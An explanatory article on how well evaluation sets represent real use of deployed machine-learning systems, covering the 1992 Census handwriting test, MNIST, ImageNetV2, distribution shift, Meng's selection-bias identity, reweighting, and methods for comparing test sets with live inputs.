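# Evaluation sets and changing task distributions in deployed machine learning

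## What it means for an evaluation set to represent real use

Developers of machine learning systems measure quality on an evaluation set, a fixed collection of cases with known correct answers. The score is useful mainly as a forecast of how the system will do on the cases people bring to it after release. The accuracy of that forecast depends on how well the evaluation set matches the deployment distribution, meaning the probabilities with which different cases, and their correct answers, arise in real use over a stated period. A handwriting-recognition competition that the US Census Bureau and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held in 1992 is a well-documented early example of a mismatch between the two.

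### The Census handwriting test

The Census Bureau wanted to know how well machines could read hand-printed characters on census forms. NIST sent each entrant a disc with more than 300,000 images of single characters for training and, some weeks later, about 85,000 unlabelled images for the test. Twenty-six organisations returned results (Wilkinson, Geist and colleagues, 1992, *The First Census Optical Character Recognition Systems Conference*). The training characters came from forms filled in by 2,100 permanent Census field workers, while 500 high-school students wrote the test characters on similar forms as a short class exercise.

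Most entrants thought the test characters were harder than the training characters. In *Effectiveness of Feature and Classifier Algorithms in Character Recognition Systems*, Wilson (1992) put the training error of most systems below 0.5%, while the 11 systems he compared misread between 3.67% and 5.07% of the test digits. Some of that gap is expected, because systems do better on examples they have learned from than on new ones. To isolate the effect of using different groups of writers, NIST ran a further study in which it trained a single classifier on digits from 450 writers in one group, then tested it on digits from other writers in both groups.

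| Error rate on digits | Tested on Census workers | Tested on students |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on Census workers | 1.7% | 6.8% |
| Trained on students | 3.5% | 3.8% |

A developer with only the Census digits would have held out some of the writers for testing and measured an error rate of 1.7%, but the error rate on the students' digits would have been four times as high.

The reason the two sets differed is less clear than later retellings suggest. The students wrote the European seven, with a crossbar, far more often, and Kodak cut one system's test error from 4.7% to 4.1% by adding only crossed sevens to its training data. But NIST also used different programs to cut the forms into single characters, an older one for the Census forms and a newer one for the student forms. Out of a possible 65,000 digits on 500 forms, the older program yielded 53,449 and the newer one 58,646. The older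 program failed mostly on digits that touched or overlapped, so some of the hardest Census digits may never have reached the training disc. Wilkinson and colleagues concluded that the explanation by type of writer had "not been proven". They noted that the results for letters counted somewhat against it, because neither set of letters was plainly the more general.

Christopher Burges, who had sat on the competition's organising committee, later rebuilt the data with Yann LeCun and Corinna Cortes. In *The MNIST Database*, they attribute the difference in difficulty to the writers, without NIST's reservation. They mixed the sources, taking 30,000 digits from each for the MNIST training set and 5,000 from each for the test set, with no writer in both sets. They reasoned that conclusions about learning methods should not depend on which samples are used for training and which for testing. MNIST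 became one of the field's most influential benchmarks, although the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) records that researchers now widely consider it too easy.

Mixing the two sources made the test fair to learning methods but no more representative of a census. The even split was a design decision, and the score depends on it. The classifier trained on Census staff's digits would have an error rate of 4.25% on an even mix, 2.2% if one digit in ten came from students, and 6.3% if nine in ten did. NIST itself had judged the students' attitude to the form "probably more representative of the attitudes of the general population" than that of the Census staff. If so, the original student-only test may have better predicted performance on real census forms.

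### Expected loss and random draws

The quantity at stake has an exact definition. Let L be the loss on one case, for example 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. The expected loss of a system f is the average of L over the deployment distribution P, with each case counting in proportion to its probability:

R(f) = Σ P(x, y) · L(f(x), y),

where x is an input, y its correct answer, and the sum runs over all possible pairs. With a loss of 0 or 1, R(f) is simply the error rate in real use.

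Nobody can compute this sum directly, because the probabilities are unknown. But a tester who can draw n cases at random from P can estimate it by averaging the n losses. Each draw has expected loss R(f), and the expectation of an average equals the average of the expectations, so the average also has expected value R(f), however small n is. The estimate is therefore unbiased, meaning that it may be too high or too low for a single sample, but its errors average to zero over repeated samples. This argument holds only if the cases come from P and the developer did not use them to build or tune f.

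Independence between the draws affects the precision of an error estimate but not its bias. The standard error measures how far such an estimate typically falls from the truth. If the true error rate is 4% and the tester draws 10,000 independent cases, the standard error is the square root of 0.04 × 0.96 / 10,000, or about 0.2 percentage points. The student test had 58,646 digits but only 500 writers. Digits written by the same person resemble each other, so the test measured performance on new writers less precisely than 58,646 independent draws would have.

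The estimate is unbiased if the cases are exchangeable, which is a weaker condition than independence. Cases are exchangeable if their joint probability stays the same under any reordering. Cards dealt from a shuffled pack are exchangeable but not independent, because each card dealt changes the odds for the next. If the evaluation cases and the next live case are exchangeable, they all have the same expected loss, so the average loss over the evaluation set is an unbiased forecast for the live case. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, give exchangeability as the reason for splitting data at random. They object that large language models learn from old text and then serve new requests, and that web text changes from year to year. A random split makes the two parts of one collection exchangeable with each other, but it doesn't affect how that collection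 relates to next month's users.

### Representative of what

All of this takes P as given, but P is partly a matter of choice. Suppose a phone company wants an evaluation set that represents the use of its support chatbot. It has to decide whose use to represent, since its present customers may write differently from those it hopes to win next year. It has to choose a period, because the questions customers ask in December, about gifts and returns, differ from those they ask in June. It also has to choose what unit to count, which can change the answer more than one might expect.

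Suppose a chatbot has 9,000 private customers who each send one message in a month and 1,000 business customers who each send 20. It answers 4% of the private customers' messages wrongly and 12% of the business customers'. The error rate is 9.5% if every message has equal weight and 4.8% if every customer does. If the unit is a task that takes five answers in a row, and each answer independently has a 5% chance of being wrong, about 23% of tasks contain at least one error. These figures are expected losses under different distributions, so none is the true one in general, and an evaluation set can match one while missing the others.

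Evaluators must also choose whether to weight errors by their consequences. Suppose version A of the chatbot errs on 3% of routine messages and 10% of messages about cancelling a contract, while version B errs on 4% and 2%. If cancellations make up 5% of messages, A has the lower error rate, 3.35% against 3.9%. But if a routine error costs the company $1 and a cancellation error $40, A's errors cost about $229 per thousand messages and B's cost $78. The entrants of 1992 faced a version of this problem, and one proposal from the floor was to weight each character's error by how often the character occurs in English. NIST and the Census Bureau advised prospective buyers to test any system on data from their own application, in a realistic setting.

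Even when the population is fixed, people mean different things by "representative". Chasalow and Levy (2021), in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, call it a foundational yet ambiguous term with a long history of dispute in statistics and politics. They cite the political theorist Hanna Pitkin, who treats the idea as one of descriptive likeness. An evaluation set that is representative in this sense is a miniature of the population. If 2% of the sevens on real forms have a crossbar, so do about 2% of the sevens in the set. An average over the set relies on this sense of the word.

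Coverage instead requires every kind of case in the population to appear in the set, in any proportion. A set with good coverage may contain far more crossed sevens than any post office receives. The student digits did well by this standard. A classifier trained on them read both groups' digits about equally well, which NIST took as a sign that the student digits contained most of the variety in the Census digits and more. "Representative" can also mean typical, as when researchers select "representative examples" to help people interpret a model. A few typical cases are nearly useless for measuring error because systems seldom fail on them.

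"Representative" can also describe how someone chose the cases rather than what the cases look like. A random draw gives every member of the population a known chance of selection, which is a reason to trust the resulting set even if, by bad luck, it contains no crossed sevens. The Census digits were not chosen this way, because 1,300 of the 3,400 field workers never returned the form and the segmentation software then removed part of what the rest had written. Lastly, people call a set representative when it is good enough for their purpose, which is reasonable as long as they name the purpose.

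### Three ways for the match to fail

A distribution over inputs x and answers y factors in two ways, P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x) = P(y) · P(x | y), where the bar means "given". Mismatches between evaluation and use are usually named according to which factor changes and which stays the same.

Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes while the right answer to each input stays the same. For example, the phone company starts selling a new handset, and questions about setting it up grow from 2% of messages to 20%. If the chatbot is less accurate on setup questions than on others, its error rate rises even though the right answers haven't changed. Crossed sevens are another example, because the correct label for a seven is the same with or without the bar.

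Label shift means that the frequencies of the answers change while the inputs that go with each answer look the same. Suppose that the chatbot must sort complaints by cause, and that a storm raises the share of network faults from 5% to 40%. Both before and during the storm, 60% of customers with a network fault write "no connection", as do 10% of customers with other problems. Before the storm, the probability that a message with those words came from a network fault was 0.05 × 0.6 / (0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.1), or 24%. During the storm it is 80%, so the best guess for the same message changes from "not a network fault" to "network fault", even though the categories mean the same as before.

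In concept shift, the right answer to the same input changes. For example, if the company shortens its return period from 30 days to 14, the answer to "Can I send back a phone after three weeks?" changes from yes to no. An evaluation set from before the change would score the chatbot's correct answer as wrong. The mix of messages can stay the same, so counting topics would not reveal the shift.

Real changes often combine the three kinds. Distinguishing them matters because each justifies a different correction, and a correction for one can do harm when applied to another.

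### Estimating, ranking and stress testing

How closely an evaluation set must match real use depends on how the result will be used. A set used to estimate the error rate in deployment must contain the same mix of cases as deployment, including the routine ones, unless the tester knows how the proportions differ. When entrants in the first conference, in 1992, discussed a follow-up, they overwhelmingly preferred images of real Census forms to artificial fields of random letters. NIST supplied paper and microfilm data for the second conference.

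An evaluation set that misestimates error rates can still rank models well. In *Cold Case*, Yadav and Bottou (2019) reconstructed the 50,000 MNIST test digits that had never been distributed and used them to check 25 years of results on the public 10,000. Error rates were slightly off, but the order of the classifiers broadly held up, which they credit to pairing, or comparing classifiers on the same digits. Suppose two classifiers misread 4% and 3.5% of 10,000 digits. On separate samples, the standard error of the difference would be 0.27 points, too large to tell which classifier is better. On a shared sample where both misread the same 3% of digits, only the digits that just one of them misreads add noise, and the standard error drops to 0.12 points.

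Pairing, or testing every model on the same cases, removes noise from the comparison but doesn't change the mix of cases. If one model is better on every kind of case, it ranks first whatever the mix. Otherwise, the ranking depends on the mix. Version A of the chatbot has a lower error rate per message than version B as long as cancellations make up less than one message in nine. On an evaluation set with equal numbers of routine and cancellation messages, B does better, with 3% errors to A's 6.5%. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026), a review of 257 papers, lists the sensitivity of rankings to test-set composition among the field's recurring concerns. A set used for ranking therefore needs the same cases for every model, enough cases on which the models differ, and realistic proportions of each kind of case when different models do better on different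 kinds.

Stress tests are meant to find failures, so their cases should be deliberately hard or strange. *EMNIST* (2017) records that the collators of the NIST data suggested using the student digits only for testing because they were more difficult. The failure rate on such a set does not predict the live error rate, which also depends on how common such cases are in use. If the chatbot fails on 60 of 200 messages that a tester wrote to confuse it, messages of that kind add 0.03 percentage points to the live error rate when they make up one in a thousand messages, and 3 points when they make up one in ten. Dhar and colleagues find no single right answer in the literature on whether to sample typical inputs or probe for weaknesses, and recommend choosing by purpose. Some entrants in 1992 had asked NIST for both a test from the same distribution as the training data and a test from a different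 one, since applications of each sort exist.

Of these uses, forecasting a live error rate places the greatest demands on the evaluation set, and the score can differ from the live rate for three reasons. First, the choice of cases can be biased, as when software discards digits that touch. Second, use can change after the tester has collected the cases, either because the world changes or because the system alters what people bring to it. Third, some facts cannot be in the records, however many records there are. For example, a tester cannot determine from the 2,100 returned forms, without further assumptions, how a machine would have read the handwriting of the 1,300 Census workers who never sent theirs back.

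## How the choice of test cases biases a score, and what reweighting repairs

A Census digit reached NIST's training disc only if a worker returned the form and a program could separate the characters, and neither step was random. Most evaluation sets are also selected in nonrandom ways. The statistician Xiao-Li Meng derived an exact formula for the resulting error in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)* (2018).

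### Meng's identity

Suppose a service receives N requests in a month and a tester scores the system on n of them. For each request, let G be 1 if the system handles it correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and let S be 1 if the request is in the evaluation set and 0 if it isn't. The score is the average of G over the selected requests. This equals the mean of S · G over all N requests divided by the mean of S, because S · G is zero for every request outside the set. The true pass rate is the mean of G over all N requests, so

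score − true rate = (mean of S · G − mean of S × mean of G) / mean of S.

The numerator is the covariance of S and G, which equals their correlation ρ times their two standard deviations. Since S is always 0 or 1 and has mean n/N, its standard deviation is √((n/N)(1 − n/N)). Dividing this by n/N leaves √((N − n)/n), and therefore

error = ρ × √((N − n)/n) × σ,

where σ is the standard deviation of G. The error thus depends on how closely selection tracks the outcome, how much of the population is missing and how much outcomes vary. Because the identity is pure algebra, it holds for any set, however the tester chose it, as long as the grades are right.

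With N = 1,000,000 requests, n = 10,000 test cases and a true pass rate of 80%, σ = √(0.8 × 0.2) = 0.4. If the correlation ρ is 0.01, the error is 0.01 × √99 × 0.4, or about 4 percentage points, and the system scores 84%. This correlation arises when the tester's procedure picks 1.05% of the requests that the system handles correctly and 0.80% of the others. A random sample of m requests has a standard error of 0.4/√m, which equals 4 points when m is 100, so the estimate from the 10,000 cases is about as accurate as one from 100 random requests.

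The usual error bars don't reflect this. A 95% confidence interval computed from the 10,000 cases runs from about 83.3% to 84.7%, far from the true rate. Random selection also produces some correlation by chance, typically of size 1/√(N − 1). Here that is 0.001, which corresponds to an error of 0.4 points, a tenth of the error in the example. In general, the ratio of the actual error to the standard error of a random sample of the same size is ρ√(N − 1), so for a fixed correlation the ratio grows with the population.

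Collecting more cases in the same way doesn't reduce the bias. If correctly handled requests remain 1.3 times as likely to enter the set, 100,000 cases will also give a score of about 84%, with an interval about a third as wide. The intuition that a large enough sample must be accurate comes from samples that include nearly everyone. The blog post *unrepresentative big surveys* (2021) explains that a 99% sample has almost no error even if the sampling was somewhat biased, but that smaller shares don't have this protection. With 990,000 of the million requests and a correlation of 0.01, the error would be only 0.04 points.

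Meng applied the identity to the 2016 US presidential election. He guessed that all the polls of the final weeks together might have reached 1% of eligible voters, or about 2.3 million people. He estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between responding and voting for Donald Trump by comparing a large online survey with the vote count. With that correlation, 2.3 million answers are as accurate as about 400 from a simple random sample. Their margin of error is about 5 percentage points, compared with the 0.06 points expected from a simple random sample of 2.3 million.

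He needed the vote count because S is 1 for every case in the sample, which makes it impossible to estimate ρ from the sample alone. An evaluator can get an equivalent check by carefully grading a small random sample of live requests. In the example above, a score from 400 random requests would have a standard error of 2 points, half the error of the score from the existing 10,000 cases.

### Where selection enters

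Testers prefer cases that they can grade easily. Mercor, which sells expert-written datasets for training AI models, also runs other organisations' benchmarks and publishes the scores. One is GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional work. According to its *Benchmarking methodology*, Mercor omits seven of the 220 public tasks because they require judging video or archive files. A model that scores 87% on the other 213 would lose less than 3 points if it failed all seven. In designing the benchmark, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (*GDPval*) excluded far more: physical work and tasks that involve extensive tacit knowledge, personal data, proprietary software or communication between people. The effect of those exclusions on a score can't be bounded in the same way, because nobody knows how large a share of the work they cover.

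Volunteers differ from other users, often in ways related to the outcome. Suppose the phone company's chatbot answers 90% of messages well, and customers can rate each answer. If 0.5% of customers with a good answer and 3% of those with a bad one leave a rating, only 60% of the rated answers will be good. Customers who agree to let the company keep their conversations for testing may also be unusual, and the direction of that bias is harder to guess.

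Some developers filter cases by difficulty, either to keep a benchmark from becoming too easy or to discard cases on which graders disagree. HealthBench Professional, a set of clinicians' conversations with ChatGPT, contains examples that OpenAI selected because its own models did poorly on them. Mercor notes that this partly confounds comparisons between models. As an extreme example, two models, A and B, might each fail 10% of requests, independently of each other. On a set containing only requests that A failed, A would score 0% and B would score 90%. Revising cases to make them harder can also bias a set. Reviewers of APEX-Agents, a Mercor benchmark of professional tasks, used language models to do this, and Epoch AI's *what do economic value benchmarks tell us* says it is unclear how unrepresentative of actual work the tasks became.

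Near-duplicates can bias a score whether the tester keeps or removes them. Suppose 40% of the chatbot's messages ask when the next bill is due, and it answers 99% of these and 75% of all others correctly. Its true pass rate is 84.6%. A tester who keeps only one copy of the billing question, reasoning that repeats add nothing, will measure about 75%. But keeping 50 rewordings of a message that few customers send would give that message far too much weight.

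Developers also remove test cases that resemble training data, since a model may have memorised the answers. Talwar (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Evaluability*, gives an example where this is counterproductive. Users of a transit agency's chatbot often ask what a monthly pass costs, so performance on that question matters even if it appears many times in the training data. Talwar proves that an evaluator who sees only the model's outputs on possibly memorised test cases can measure its accuracy if, and essentially only if, a small number of inputs accounts for nearly all use. A score that includes memorised answers then still predicts performance in use, because users will ask the same questions and receive the same answers. When inputs are mostly new, a high score on memorised cases is a poor predictor of performance on the next request, so the evaluator needs test cases the model hasn't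 seen.

### ImageNetV2 and the reply

The best-known attempt to rebuild an evaluation set shows how much scores depend on how test cases are chosen. For almost a decade, developers of image classifiers had measured their progress on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues repeated the procedure that had produced its test images to see whether the classifiers would do as well on new ones.

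The researchers took photographs from Flickr, one of ImageNet's original sources, using only uploads from a similar period. They showed grids of 48 images to workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and asked them to select the images that belonged to a given category. At least ten workers saw each image. The share who selected it, called its selection frequency, served as a measure of how clearly the image showed the object. The grids also contained original ImageNet images, so the researchers could estimate selection frequencies for the old set. For each category, they drew ten new images with a spread of frequencies that matched the old set's, which gave a test set of 10,000 images.

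Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on the new images. The best model dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%, and the much older AlexNet from 56.5% to 44.0%. Sampling error could not explain the drop, since it is at most about 1 point on 10,000 images. The results also did not fit overfitting, in which developers tune their models to the old test images over the years. Later models had more opportunity for such tuning, so they should have gained less on the new images than on the old. Instead, each extra point on the old set went with about 1.1 points on the new one. The ranking also hardly changed, with the former leader coming third and AlexNet staying 64th.

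Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. They built two more sets from the same pool of candidate photographs to test how much accuracy depended on the way images were selected.

| Rule for choosing images | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy from the original set |
|---|---|---|
| Match the original frequencies | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
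| Highest frequencies in each category | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

The researchers had checked the labels in all three sets, yet the choice of rule moved accuracy by about 14 points. That is roughly the whole spread among the convolutional networks they tested, excluding AlexNet and models of similar accuracy.

The set with matched frequencies gave much lower accuracy than the original, even though its average selection frequency was slightly higher (73% against 71%). Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of the drop to the matching. Ten workers give only a noisy estimate of an image's true selection frequency. The Flickr pool contained many unclear images, so a high estimate there was often partly luck, whereas the ImageNet images had already passed a filter. A Flickr image therefore tended to have a lower true frequency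 than an ImageNet image with the same estimate.

Engstrom and colleagues compare this to matching fair coins with coins that always land heads. If you toss every coin ten times, a few fair coins will land heads every time. Their records match those of the rigged coins, but each still has only a 50% chance of landing heads on the next toss. In a simplified model of ImageNetV2, the matched set is a mixture of the intended distribution and the unfiltered pool. The intended distribution's share is n/(n + c), where n is the number of workers per image and c is a constant that describes the pool. If c is 4, that share is 71% with ten workers and 91% with 40.

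The researchers then collected new judgements of each image from 40 workers. The average frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones, so the new set scored lower, not higher as it had first appeared. Reweighting the new images by these more accurate frequencies reduced the accuracy gap from 11.7 to 5.7 points. That estimate still contained some noise, and correcting for it with a statistical model reduced the gap to 3.6 points, give or take 1.5. The original workers' judgements also suggest that noise widens the gap. When the researchers repeated the matching with five workers per image instead of ten, the gap grew from 12 to 14 points.

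The reply supports the view that the new images were harder, but it attributes most of the extra difficulty to an accident of the procedure. It also weakens the original finding that better models lost less. After the correction, each point gained on the old set corresponded to 1.01 ± 0.09 points on the new one, so the data no longer show that pattern. The remaining gap could come from differences between workers, a real change in the photographs, or some overfitting.

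### A 2026 extension of GDPval

A similar question arises for the tasks that developers now use to measure professional work. For GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues had industry experts write tasks based on their own work. Other experts then compared each model's output with a human's without knowing which was which. Mercor instead uses a language model to grade GDPval's public tasks, and has extended the set with 132 apparently unpublished tasks of its own. The scores below come from Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*, a live leaderboard.

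| Model | 213 public tasks | Mercor's extension | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 85.9% | 76.4% | −9.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 88.3% | 75.8% | −12.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 86.5% | 70.9% | −15.6 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 87.0% | 70.0% | −17.0 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 86.6% | 68.7% | −17.9 |

Part of the drop may come from training on the public tasks or tuning to them, but the new tasks may also be harder. Mercor is deliberately making a new version of APEX-Agents harder by moving information that a model needs into emails and other files, where the model has to find it (Mercor, 2026). The company's extension of HLE, a set of difficult academic questions, is instead easier than the original. Claude Opus 5 scores 52.0% on the original questions and 61.0% on the extension, and GPT-5.6 Terra scores 44.9% and 70.7%. Since new questions can be easier or harder than the old ones, the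 size of a drop is poor evidence of overfitting. Mercor also has a commercial interest in the result, because doubts about public tasks make private, expert-written ones more valuable.

Older models could help separate the explanations. OpenAI released the public tasks in September 2025, so a model whose training ended before then cannot have learned from them. If the scores of such models drop as much on the extension as those of newer models, difficulty is the more likely cause.

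Unlike on ImageNetV2, the order of the models changes. Argon has the lowest public score of the five and the highest score on the extension. But the public scores lie within 2.4 points of each other, and with 213 tasks the standard error of each could be as large as 2.4 points, so the public scores are weak evidence of how these models rank. An earlier version of the table from Mercor gives a somewhat stronger hint of a real reversal, with Claude Fable 5 seven points behind Claude Opus 5 on the public tasks and 2.4 points ahead on the extension. The tables list only the five models with the highest scores on the extension. This selection favours models whose scores dropped little, so the average drop across all models may be larger.

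### Reweighting to the real mix

When a tester knows how the evaluation set differs from real use, reweighting can correct part of the error in the score. Suppose a set of 1,000 cases contains 800 coding requests and 200 writing requests, while real use is 30% coding and 70% writing. The system gets 90% of the coding cases and 60% of the writing cases right. Its raw score is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 60% = 84%. Weighted by the real proportions, the estimate is 0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 60% = 69%.

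Survey statisticians call this post-stratification. The tester sorts the cases into groups after collecting them, averages the results within each group and combines the averages in the population's proportions. Importance weighting reaches the same figure by giving each case a weight, which is its kind's share in deployment divided by its kind's share in the evaluation set. A coding case has a weight of 0.30/0.80 = 0.375 and a writing case 0.70/0.20 = 3.5. Multiplying a kind's share of the set by its weight gives its share in deployment, so the weighted average counts each kind in its real proportion. The tester can also divide the inputs more finely, down to a separate weight for every possible case, if they can estimate each case's probability in deployment and in the evaluation set.

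The correction costs precision, because the result now rests mostly on the 200 writing cases. A standard formula for the effective sample size is

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

Here the weights sum to 1,000 and their squares sum to 800 × 0.375² + 200 × 3.5² = 2,562.5, so the effective size is 1,000² / 2,562.5, or about 390. Meng's identity leads to the same penalty. Variation in the weights increases the identity's middle factor, and when the set is a small part of the population, this amounts to dividing n by 1 + CV², where CV is the standard deviation of the weights divided by their mean. In the example CV² is 1.5625, and 1,000 / 2.5625 is again about 390.

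The formula treats results as equally variable in both groups. Writing results vary more here, so a direct calculation gives a slightly lower figure, equivalent to about 360 random cases. The weighted score has a standard error of 2.4 points, compared with 1.5 for 1,000 random requests. Adding 300 writing cases would lower it to 1.6, but having ten times as many coding cases would leave it at 2.4. A tester with money for more cases should therefore check which groups have the largest weights.

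Test cases can also be grouped by their correct answers instead of their inputs, which is appropriate under label shift. Suppose the phone company's system reports a network fault whenever a customer writes "no connection". As in the storm example, 60% of customers with a fault write this and 10% of other customers do, so the system is right on 60% of faults and 90% of other complaints. When faults are 5% of complaints, its accuracy is 88.5%. When a storm raises them to 40%, its accuracy is 78%. To compute the new accuracy, the company must know how common faults have become, but live inputs arrive without correct answers, and estimating accuracy without them requires further assumptions.

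Errors in the assumed mix of tasks carry over into the reweighted score. Testers may take the mix from usage logs or from maps of benchmark tasks onto occupations. If writing is 60% of use rather than the assumed 70%, the correct estimate is 72%, so an error of 10 points in the mix changes the score by 3 points. Kinds of case that are rare in the test set can cause larger errors. If a kind makes up 5% of use but has only one example among 1,000 test cases, that example gets a weight of 50, and the score differs by 5 points depending on whether the system passes it. Statisticians often trim such weights, accepting some bias in exchange for a steadier estimate.

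### What weights cannot repair

Reweighting cannot make up for a kind of case that is missing from the evaluation set, because there are no results to weight. Suppose 10% of live requests include an image, no test case does, and the weighted pass rate on requests without images is 69%. The overall pass rate could then be anywhere from 62.1%, if the system fails every request with an image, to 72.1%, if it passes them all. The tester can report that range or narrow it by adding test cases that include images.

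Weights also correct only for differences that someone has recorded. Reweighting by topic assumes that, within each topic, the test cases resemble the live ones in everything that affects the result. If they don't, weighting can increase the error. Suppose the 200 writing cases came from a contractor who kept only difficult ones. If the system handles 90% of live writing requests correctly, the same as coding, its true pass rate is 90%. The raw score of 84% is then 6 points too low, but the weighted score of 69% is 21 points too low, because weighting gives the unrepresentative writing cases more influence. By Meng's identity, weighting helps when it brings the correlation between weighted selection and outcome closer to zero by enough to outweigh the loss of precision, but the tester cannot measure that correlation from the sample.

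A recorded characteristic may be measured poorly, as selection frequency was in ImageNetV2. Even with 40 workers per image, straightforward reweighting left a gap 2 points larger than the analysis that allowed for noise did. An automatic classifier that sorts live requests into coding and writing can cause the same problem if it often confuses the two.

Weighting fails for a different reason under concept shift, where the correct answers themselves change. After the phone company shortens its return period to 14 days, the old evaluation set still lists 30 days as the correct answer. Suppose questions about returns make up 5% of the set and 20% of live messages, and the updated chatbot correctly answers 90% of questions on every topic under the new rule. If only 10% of its answers about returns match the old answers, its raw score is 86% and its weighted score is 74%, so weighting moves the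 estimate further from the true 90%. The company has to replace the outdated answers before weighting the scores.

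## Comparing an evaluation set with live inputs

Reweighting works only if the tester knows how the evaluation set differs from real use. The tester can learn this by comparing the set with live inputs, but these usually arrive without correct answers, so at first the tester can compare only what people ask. The tester can sort both collections into categories and compare the shares, or convert the texts into numbers and measure how far apart the two collections are. A statistical test can also check whether both collections could have come from the same distribution.

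### Category maps

To make a category map, a tester fixes a list of categories, assigns every test case and every live input to one or more of them, and compares the proportions in each category. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) uses the same steps to make a large map for AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks in environments such as web browsers and code repositories. It compares agent benchmarks with the US labour market rather than with live inputs.

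The researchers gathered 43 benchmarks containing 72,342 tasks. They took their categories from O\*NET, a US government database of occupations and the activities they involve. One tree of categories divides work into 23 job families, then into occupations and their tasks. Another divides it into 41 activities, such as getting information or working with computers. To save money, the researchers sampled from the larger benchmarks, which left 10,288 tasks to label. They gave GPT-5 each task description along with a tree and told it to list every branch the task belonged to. They then compared the number of tasks in each category with employment and pay figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

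The tasks are concentrated in the "computer and mathematical" job family, where most of them are programming tasks. That family accounts for 7.6% of US employment, so a pure programming benchmark leaves out the occupations of the other 92.4%. Many of those jobs involve physical work that no software agent could do, but people in some of the neglected families work mainly on computers.

| Job family | Share of its work that is digital | Share of benchmark examples |
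|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% |
| Legal | 70% | 0.3% |

Together the benchmarks cover 13 of the 23 job families (56.5%) and 35 of the 41 activities (85.4%). A benchmark's size has little to do with its coverage. GDPval covers 47.8% of the job families with 220 tasks, while WorkArena covers 26.1% with 16,833. This is a loose measure of coverage, since a single task is enough to count a family as covered.

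Comparing an evaluation set with live inputs by category depends on labelling the tasks accurately. Wang and colleagues describe their label check twice, with different numbers of annotators and tasks, but agreement between people and the model is between 89% and 93% in both accounts. Some disagreements have no right answer. "Build a music recommendation system", for example, could belong under media or computing. Even a fairly accurate labeller can badly distort a small category. If 50 of 10,000 tasks are legal work and the labeller wrongly files 1% of the rest under "legal", about two-thirds of the tasks in that category will be there by mistake. Agreement between models is weaker evidence than agreement with people, because models can agree on the same wrong label. In *Messier*, Krsteski, Meyer and colleagues (2026) had three language models vote on an occupation code for each task in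 30 benchmarks, and a majority agreed on 88.3% of the tasks.

Weighting by employment suits Wang and colleagues' question, which was how much of the economy's work the benchmarks cover. It is a poor way to forecast a deployed system's error rate, because workers in different jobs send very different numbers of requests. If each worker in the computing family sends 20 requests a day and every other worker sends one every two days, computing has 7.6% of the workers and 77% of the requests. Weighting by pay has the same problem, and neither weight includes schoolwork, hobbies or private medical questions. The system's own logs are a better source of shares for a forecast, although they describe only the people who already use it.

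Even with the right weights, a map cannot show differences within a category. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that many benchmark tasks are simplified versions of the work they represent. Wording can also matter as much as subject. Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, cite an industrial maintenance benchmark on which the pass rate fell from 80.6% to 48.6% when the requests used the vague phrasing of machine operators. A map by topic would put both versions of the requests in the same category and show a perfect match.

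### Distances between embeddings

An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings tend to get similar lists. The tester runs the test cases and live inputs through the same model, then finds the test case nearest to each live input. A live input with no test case nearby may indicate a gap in the evaluation set. This method can uncover a kind of message that nobody had thought to make a category for, such as complaints about a fault that appeared last week.

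The distances have no natural scale, so the tester needs a baseline. A simple baseline is the distance between two random halves of last month's live inputs. If the evaluation set is no further from the live inputs than the two halves are from each other, there is no sign of a gap. The collections should be equal in size, because the nearest neighbour gets closer as a collection grows, even if its mix stays the same.

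Which evaluation set is closer to the live inputs also depends on the embedding. For example, a company might have two candidate sets for messages that differ only in topic and style. Set A is 3 units from the live inputs in topic and 1 in style, while set B is 1 unit away in topic and 3 in style. An embedding that doubles differences in topic puts A at a distance of √(6² + 1²), or 6.1, and B at √(2² + 3²), or 3.6, so B is closer. With an embedding that doubles differences in style, an equally correct calculation reverses the two figures and makes A closer.

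Which embedding is better depends on what makes the system fail. "Can I send back a phone after three weeks?" and "Can I send back a phone after three months?" are nearly the same text, so most embeddings will put them close together, but under a 30-day return rule they have different answers. Before relying on an embedding, the tester can check it on cases people have already graded. If the system's successes and failures are thoroughly mixed among near neighbours, the closeness of two inputs in that embedding is no evidence that the system will do equally well on them.

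### Two-sample tests

A two-sample test starts from the hypothesis that both collections are random draws from the same distribution and measures how surprising the observed difference would then be. One version uses a kernel, a function that gives a high value to similar pairs of texts and a low value to dissimilar ones. Its measure of difference is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), whose square is

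MMD² = average similarity within the evaluation set + average similarity within the live inputs − 2 × average similarity between the two.

In the earlier example, coding made up 80% of the evaluation set and 30% of real use, and writing made up the rest. If the similarity is 1 for two requests of the same kind and 0 otherwise, the average similarity is 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68 between two random test cases, 0.3² + 0.7² = 0.58 between two live inputs, and 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.38 between a test case and a live input. MMD² is therefore 0.68 + 0.58 − 2 × 0.38 = 0.50. It would be zero if both had the same mix.

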